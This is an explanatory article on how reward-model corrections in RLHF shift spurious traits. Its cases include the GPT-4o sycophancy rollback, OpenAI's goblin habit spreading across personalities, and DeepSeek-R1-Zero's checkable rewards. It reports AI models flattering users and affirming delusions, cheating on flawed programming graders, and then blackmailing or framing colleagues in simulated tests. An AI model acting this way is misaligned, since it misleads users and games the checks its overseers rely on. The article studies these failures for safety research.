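E is the average over the audit distribution, the fixed set of test answers. The coefficients work as in the *SEAL* regression, so g₁ is the number of points per unit of trait 1. To remove the reliance on trait 1, the researchers subtract its contribution from every score:

corrected reward = R(x,y) − g₁ · φ₁(x,y)

where φ₁ is the amount of trait 1 in the answer. If they run the regression again on the same answers, the coefficient for trait 1 is exactly zero and the other coefficients are the same as before. A test for the targeted trait on those answers will therefore always pass.

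Training, however, depends on the answers the policy writes. In these answers, the traits may correlate differently than in the audit set, so the regression can give different coefficients. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a gap of this kind with DPO, in which the trained policy's probabilities imply a reward. This implied reward was only weakly related to length in the kind of comparisons used for training, but substantially related to it in answers sampled from the trained policy. They then added a length penalty, and the answers got shorter. According to Lamparth and colleagues, length still accounted for 19 to 37% of the variation in the implied reward on the policy's own answers in 11 of 12 settings.

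### Sorting the outcomes

To judge a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the corrected one. They measure the change in true reward, which is the quality developers want, and check whether any other spurious trait has changed. A trait is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured traits are known. A reward model may still score a spurious trait.

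| True reward after the correction | Other spurious traits stay put | Another spurious trait moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO runs at λ = 8 belong in the bottom right cell if TriviaQA accuracy stands in for the true reward and stated confidence counts as spurious. Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because the overall improvement in the answers hides the new problem.

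Overcorrection can happen because the researchers subtracted too much or because the trait carried some real information about quality, as length often does. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting several different fractions of the estimated amount and repeating the test for each. If some fraction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the trait was probably informative.

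The choice of audit set can also determine the outcome of the correction. In a simulation with a nonlinear reward, changing only the average value of the targeted trait in the audit answers reversed the sign of the estimated coefficient and moved the correction from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

### What tests on fixed answers cannot tell apart

The first of the paper's two main theorems covers every test that uses only the audit answers, their traits, their true rewards, and their scores before and after the correction. According to the theorem, there are four reference policies for which all this information is identical, yet training on the corrected reward leads to success for one, contaminated success for another, substitution for a third, and overcorrection for the fourth.

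The proof can be followed with a numerical example. Suppose answers have three traits, length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The true reward is accuracy alone, and the reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy. In the audit answers the three traits are independent, so the regression gives each a coefficient of 1, and removing length leaves confidence + accuracy. All of this is the same for every reference policy.

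The reference policies differ only in how length goes together with the other two traits in their own answers. If the traits follow a normal distribution, training to the KL-penalised optimum raises the mean of each trait by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded traits, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes mean confidence by minus its covariance with length, divided by β, and the same holds for accuracy. This is the covariance rule again, applied to the part of the reward that the correction took out. With β = 0.5, the results are:

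| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Policy C resembles the GRPO result, since its confident answers tend to be short and its accurate ones long. (The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence for B and C, which makes confidence fall by 1 instead of rising. The definition of substitution counts movement in either direction, including a fall that developers might welcome.)

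The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Some evidence suggests that tests on fixed answers are still useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and then optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's RewardBench accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 with best-of-N selection and 0.61 with PPO. Such a benchmark can help a developer choose between reward models, but it will not show what a particular correction did to a particular policy.

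The proof also holds only if the audit answers differ from the reference policy's. If the researchers sample the audit answers from the reference policy and know β, they can weight each answer by exp(R/β) to estimate the policy that training will produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy towards answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

Tests that only rank answers also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking intact but has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. Subtracting a trait usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can alter how hard training pushes on every remaining trait without changing ranking accuracy.

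By the second theorem, tests can separate the outcomes if they also use answers from the two trained policies. The proof is almost immediate, because the outcomes are defined by changes in average traits and average true reward, which can be computed from the policies' answers. The same check works for DPO and for repairs to the training data, since it needs only a policy trained with the correction and one trained without it.

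The condition is harder to meet than the proof suggests, because it requires measuring the true reward. In practice, the test needs a stand-in such as TriviaQA accuracy. The test also uses only averages, so it would detect no drift if a policy became much more confident on half of all questions and less confident by the same amount on the other half.

### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two existing methods for removing length bias. A calibration by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. A probe by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt, and removes it. Several researchers worked on both the probe and the retest, so the comparison between the two methods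 is not fully independent.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family as the policy in the GRPO runs, wrote 64 answers to each prompt. Five reward models each scored the answers with and without the corrections, to select the highest-scoring one in each case. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

On AlpacaEval, the calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, and there the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The two figures can diverge because some prompts call for longer answers than others, and pooling mixes that difference with the reward model's preference between long and short answers to one prompt.

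After the calibration, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. The calibration improved the selected answers for two reward models, worsened them for two and made little difference for one, as measured by a win rate that adjusts for length. For one of the two with worse answers, a reward model from Ai2, accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

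The probe did better. It moved the correlation within prompts towards zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval, and four of them then won 51.5 to 54.4% of comparisons against their uncorrected versions. The Ai2 model won only 46.2%. It had already slightly favoured shorter answers, so the probe had no bias towards length to remove.

Most of these differences are small, and the researchers used one standard calibration setting for all the reward models. They did not measure confidence, flattery or any other trait in the selected answers. Where quality fell, the cause could therefore be either overcorrection or substitution.

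### What the published work reports, and what it would need to

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning to see whether they had checked for substitution. None reported enough to show that its method had removed a bias cleanly. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retest. Twelve others tested the trained policy and found better answers, but did not report what happened to the other spurious traits. The remaining 13 did not measure how the policy's quality changed. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although a length correction is likely to affect it. Missing evidence doesn't show that a method failed, so most of these methods may still work well.

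The researchers recommend that anyone proposing a correction use it to select answers with best-of-N or to train a model with a short run of PPO or GRPO, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward. The comparison should cover quality and, at a minimum, length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not share the reward's criteria, because a judge that does may repeat the reward's mistakes.

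They also recommend repeating the comparison with at least two reference policies from different model families, since the theorem shows that the starting policy alone can decide the outcome. Researchers should publish the spread of scores before and after the correction, and measure how much scores still depend on length among answers to the same prompt. The GRPO experiment did not follow all of these recommendations, because it used only one reference policy.

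Researchers still need these checks when they correct several traits together. A joint correction can set every targeted coefficient to zero on the audit answers, but those traits can still drift in training, and the correction does not protect against changes in traits that nobody listed. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers claim only that they found no substitution among the traits they measured. A check limited to length, confidence and sycophancy would miss the excessive refusals that Miao and colleagues saw, unless the refusals also lowered the measured quality.

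## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Unlike the length penalty in the previous section, which altered an existing reward, this update involved adding a new one. OpenAI believes the new reward helped weaken the main reward's effect, which had been limiting flattery.

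The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two posts on the incident, the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model congratulated the user on "stepping into something very big". Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

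### The new reward signal

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Each update involves new post-training and combines many small changes that OpenAI has tested separately. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Lambert describes the signal as coming through a reward model, though OpenAI gives no details.

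OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A more specific post on 2 May argued that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI calls this its early assessment, and outsiders cannot test it because OpenAI has not published the rewards, their weights or the training data. Neither post reports the most direct check, a training run that left out only the thumbs signal. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible cause, but it is unclear how much it contributed compared with the fresher data or the memory changes.

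### How adding a reward weakens the others

A model can lose its training against flattery even when no part of that training is removed, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The reference policy flatters the user 20% of the time and is candid 80% of the time. The primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and β is 0.5. The developers then add a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and give it 40% of the total weight, leaving 60% for the primary reward.

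| Reward used in training | Lead of the candid answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward alone | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| Mix, if thumbs do not depend on flattery | 0.6 | 7.0% |
| Mix, if thumbs favour flattery by 1 point | 0.2 | 14.4% |
| Mix, if thumbs favour flattery by 2 points | −0.2 | 27.2% |

In the second row, the new reward is neutral about flattery, yet flattering answers become twice as common as under the primary reward alone. In the third row they are more than four times as common, although the combined reward still favours candour and training still reduces flattery from its starting level of 20%. The combined reward favours flattery only in the last row. An update can therefore be much more flattering than the version it replaces even when its combined reward does not favour flattery.

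The dilution in the second row happens because the weights must add up to a fixed total. The same would happen if NVIDIA added a sixth attribute to its five and rescaled the weights. If the developers kept the primary reward at full strength and added a neutral thumbs score to it, the KL-penalised formula would give 3.3% again. GRPO would still dilute the primary reward, because it divides by the standard deviation. If the two signals vary independently and by equal amounts, the standard deviation of their sum is 1.41 times that of the primary reward alone, so the push against flattery falls to 71% of its original strength. OpenAI does not say which algorithm it used.

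Lambert goes further than OpenAI and thinks the thumbs signal overpowered the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve. The covariance rule could explain this, because answers may vary a good deal in warmth towards the user even on questions the model nearly always gets right.

### Why the tests did not catch it

Before a launch, OpenAI evaluates the new model offline on fixed sets of prompts, runs safety tests, has experienced staff try the model, and runs A/B tests with a small number of users. For this update, the offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet added them to the launch process. The safety tests that could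 block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward came from. A model trained to earn approval could therefore be expected to do well on the test. Lamparth and colleagues advise against this kind of overlap between reward and judge.

The only warning came from the hands-on sessions, where some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and in its second post it called this the wrong decision.

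### Do people's preferences reward flattery?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of how preference data might encourage flattery. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 traits, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive traits, but so was truthfulness in the main analysis. No single trait changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

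The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It gave a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The tests were demanding because each persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons.

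During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. But best-of-N selection with the same reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to do so. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

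*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right by having a language model grade both the user's claim and the answer. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but it was 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For the same kind of claims in Community Alignment, it was −2.3 points, meaning the preferred answer was more often the less agreeable one.

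As with jargon, training can magnify a weak preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred in 59% of Anthropic's pairs. Training at β = 0.5 with a reward model that learned exactly this preference would double the odds of an agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train on these datasets, so they did not measure this effect.

Thumbs data may be worse than these datasets in one respect, because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data lead to more sycophantic rewards than ratings from independent people, since someone who holds a false belief is likely to approve of an answer that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena result for moral claims is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the conjecture.

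AI graders can introduce the same preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each set of instructions, and on a matching set that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original instructions for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is.

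### Evidence for an earlier origin

The strongest evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measured whether a model gives up a correct answer when challenged, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

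The biggest late increase was in OLMo 3's tendency to echo the user's opinions, which rose by 2.2 points in preference training and by 11.7 points in the final stage. Yang and colleagues describe that stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. There is no obvious reason for such rewards to depend on a user's opinions, so the increase may be a case of off-target drift.

These findings don't contradict OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues explain how sycophantic a finished model is, whereas OpenAI was trying to explain why one version was more sycophantic than the last. The open models learned from prepared comparisons, not live user ratings. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so human preferences could have shaped that data. Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic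 than the supervised version it started from.

### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues' correction to the reward, which came up earlier as a fixed deduction, was designed for this problem. Among all policies that agree with a user's false belief no more often than the reference policy does, it gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. In the notation used here, the deduction for an agreeing answer is

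β · log(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the mean of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same mean over its correcting answers. If the result is negative, training would reduce agreement anyway, so the deduction is zero.

For the business plan, the formula deducts 0.2 points in the last row of the table, which lowers flattery from 27.2% to the reference policy's 20%. It deducts nothing in the third row, because 14.4% is still below 20%. The correction would therefore have missed a fourfold increase over the previous version's 3.3%. To get back to 3.3% in that row, the developers would have to know that flattery had increased and deduct 0.8 points.

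Agreement is hard to detect reliably because it is often implicit, for example in which facts an answer leaves out. A policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. How much ordinary usefulness the smaller correction preserves is still unknown.

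### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in the feedback it collects.

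OpenAI's later figures suggest a large improvement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the model's main advances, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong review, quotes the measurements. On fixed prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI designed and ran these tests, and it compared GPT-5 with a later GPT-4o than the version it had withdrawn. According to the review, the drop is welcome, but training against obvious flattery may leave subtler forms in place. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance.

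Memory is a separate risk because it can affect answers without further training. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in real use. Still, OpenAI's first post had offered more personalisation as part of the remedy, including a choice of default personalities. A reward for one ChatGPT personality led to the incident in the next section.

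## How a reward for one ChatGPT personality spread goblins

ChatGPT users can choose a personality for the assistant. One option, Nerdy, used a system prompt that told the model to be a playful, wise mentor and enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also trained its models to follow that prompt, using a reward signal designed for the personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, this reward led the models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, even for users who had not chosen Nerdy. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including the remark that "ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit did little harm, and it is easier to study than flattery because it can be measured by counting words.

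### Tracing the words

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as expressions that recur with little connection to what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

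OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but the company has not published the starting rate, which may have been very low. Raw counts can also mislead because users sometimes ask about creatures, and OpenAI later found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference but could not easily explain why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, and OpenAI began to suspect the training.

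OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. It looked at how the reward signals scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

Comparing answers to the same task removes the effect of the task itself, since a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins whatever the reward. It also gives the gap in average score between answers with a trait and answers without it, which is used in the covariance rule. The covariance between the trait and the reward is p(1 − p) times this gap, where p is the share of answers with the trait. OpenAI published how often the gap was positive but not how large it was, so nobody outside the company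 can calculate how strongly training pushed the model to use the word.

### A word riding on a rewarded style

The audit doesn't establish whether the Nerdy reward scored creature metaphors highly in themselves, which would make them a covered dimension. It may instead have scored playfulness highly, and the playful answers happened to contain more goblins, which would make the word "goblin" a correlated dimension. OpenAI's post supports both readings. It describes "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but its account of the spread starts with a reward for playful style, with "goblin" appearing in only some of the rewarded answers.

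The rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used on jargon and flattery could test whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or only the playful style it appeared in. A researcher would replace the goblin in each answer with an equally playful image that has no creature in it, then score both versions. If the scores matched, the word was rewarded only because it came with the style.

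The right repair depends on whether the reward favours playfulness in general or only creature metaphors. If it favours playfulness, removing goblins from the training data could let another playful habit replace them. OpenAI did find other creature words, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but these don't show which the reward favours, since a reward for creature metaphors would have produced them too.

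### From one personality to all the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. If each prompt had its own distribution over answers, as in the idealised derivation, the reward could not have changed answers written without that prompt. To check whether it had, OpenAI tracked how often answers mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose under the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

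A change in shared parameters could raise the rate of goblin mentions by the same proportion in Nerdy answers and in others. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.025% of other answers mention a goblin, and that training raises the log-odds of the word by 1.1 under every prompt. Both rates then roughly triple, to about 6% and 0.075%. The second increase is tiny, but answers without the Nerdy personality make up nearly all of ChatGPT's output.

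Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of leak in a controlled setting, with goblins as one of four behaviours. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward, on two open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, using demonstrations that all contained the word "goblin", then counted how often each copy used the word under the other prompts.

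How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the smaller model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under the others. The habit tended to spread less when the training prompt gave the model a more unusual role. The researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Across the four behaviours, a greater distance was associated with less spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger.

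One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The model mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than the average elsewhere. This evidence suggests that training under the Nerdy prompt would not by itself make goblins common in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

The effects of training under a specific system prompt spread much further when the researchers had first taught the model the goblin habit with no system prompt.

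| Training | Goblins under the specific prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the specific prompt barely increased the habit under other prompts when it came first, but increased it by about 22 points when the model already had the habit. The second case may be closer to OpenAI's situation, because its models went through many rounds of training, some of them on text that already contained goblins. However, the demonstrations were much more extreme than anything ChatGPT is likely to have learned from, and a habit may not spread the same way under fine-tuning on examples as it does under reinforcement learning.

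### From one model to the next

OpenAI describes the rest of the spread as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the favoured answers mention a creature, so creatures appear more often in the answers the model writes during training. OpenAI uses some of those answers as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model mention creatures more readily. The next round of rewards then acts on more answers that mention them. OpenAI adds that preference data built from such answers can have the same effect.

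The loop also weakens the KL penalty. A reference policy trained on demonstrations that often mention goblins already uses the word, so the model being trained gets no extra penalty for using it.

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers, and the reward is 0.5 points higher for answers with a goblin. At β = 0.5, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a goblin by 2.7, which raises the share to 0.27%. If each new model starts from 0.1%, each one ends at 0.27%. If fine-tuning instead fully reproduces the previous model's rate of goblin answers, the third model reaches about 2% with the same reward and penalty. Real fine-tuning data mixes generated answers with other text, so the growth would be slower.

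This could explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did even without Nerdy. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it knew the cause, so its fixes came too late for that model. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was also used in GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning, so the habit may have come from both the fine-tuning data and the reward.

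### What an ablation would test

OpenAI's evidence is mostly correlational. Answers that mentioned creatures scored higher under the reward for the Nerdy personality, mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the creature words appeared in the fine-tuning data. These findings fit together well, but OpenAI writes only that they suggest transfer from the Nerdy training. Some other part of training could have raised mentions under all prompts at once, and the search of the fine-tuning data doesn't show how much those examples contributed.

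OpenAI intervened once, by retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. This tested the effect of the prompt, not the reward. Nerdy answers contained two thirds of all mentions, so removing the prompt would cut the total by about that much even if the model stayed the same.

Two ablations, training runs that each leave out one ingredient, would help explain how goblins spread, but OpenAI reports neither. A run without the Nerdy reward would show whether goblins still increased in ordinary conversations. A run that kept the reward but used no generated answers in later fine-tuning would show how much of the spread comes from shared parameters alone. Repeating the training of a flagship model would be expensive, but a smaller model trained in the same way might be enough to separate the effect of shared parameters from that of the generated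 answers.

### The repairs

OpenAI retired Nerdy, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. For GPT-5.5, it relied on an instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had made public on GitHub. Wired reported on the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

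An instruction in the system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it works only where developers include it and the model obeys. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests and then told it in the system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26% of them, compared with none before the training.

They also tested a way to stop the spread during training. It adds a KL penalty on the model's answers with no system prompt, which keeps the default behaviour near its starting point while the model learns something new under another prompt. With the penalty, the smaller model trained as a helpful assistant mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under its training prompt and 4.5% under the others, down from 39% without the penalty. Unlike filtering for particular words, this method does not require a developer to know in advance that goblins are the problem.

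OpenAI does not appear to have published later figures, so it is unclear how well its repairs worked in the models that followed GPT-5.5.

### When the rewarded habit is cheating

More serious behaviour can spread in the same way. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full reward to some answers that did not solve the problem. By the end of training, the model cheated in about 50% of its answers under the training prompt and 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. Their penalty on the default behaviour reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but it prevented most of the improvement at programming. That improvement was only a few points anyway, about as much as the results varied between runs.

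In this experiment, one habit spread from prompt to prompt. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that cheating can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny replicated the finding at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that the model could earn the reward by cheating. They then tested it in situations unrelated to programming, such as a simulated office where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague to serve its own interests.

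Misbehaviour on these tests rose at about the point in training when cheating began, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes also misbehaved less. Because the researchers chose which models could cheat, this second comparison is the kind of control that the goblin case lacks.

The reward did not depend on how the model treated colleagues, but that trait changed along with one the reward did cover. Jose and Stastny think the model had learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad conduct in general. To test this kind of explanation, they trained a model on roughly 19,000 documents they had written linking cheating to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Learning to cheat then made that model reason in more consequentialist terms, but it did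 not have this effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

One remedy is to fix the grader. Another, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but in Jose and Stastny's runs its scores for wider misbehaviour were close to those of models that never cheated. Putting the same message into about 56,000 training documents beforehand did not work. The model spoke approvingly of cheating when asked, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents.

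Jose and Stastny tested the prompt on a single model and one set of problems, and other researchers have had less success with it. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no measurable benefit in a replication at the UK AI Security Institute. In Zhao's programming experiment, cheating rates with the prompt were still between 23% and 45%. According to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the bad behaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training.

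## Rewarding only correct answers: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The cheating models in the previous section trained on a faulty grader. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with rules that were much harder to exploit but checked only the final answer and the format. Some other traits of its answers changed anyway, and the rest stayed as pretraining had left them. DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025 together with its successor, R1, and *Nature* published the paper on both that September.

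### The rules and the gain

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had only pretrained, mostly on Chinese and English web pages and e-books. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, arguing that human demonstrations often leave out useful steps such as checking one's own work.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Programs had to pass hidden tests, and most of the other questions were multiple choice. Another rule checked that the model put its reasoning and answer between the required markers.

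On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base, scored 39.2%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a standard set of problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

DeepSeek preferred rule-based rewards because a learned reward is easier to exploit. In one run with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests. An outside researcher told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because the answers can be verified, whereas people's reading preferences are subjective.

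### Why a checkable reward covers less

A rule that checks only the final answer against a reference gives a clear solution and an incoherent one the same score if their answers match. A reward model trained on human comparisons is likely to score them differently, because people notice clarity, tone and language even when nobody asks them to. Learned rewards therefore affect many traits by accident. Some of these effects are harmful, such as encouraging flattery and length, but others preserve traits whose value a developer would notice only after the model lost them.

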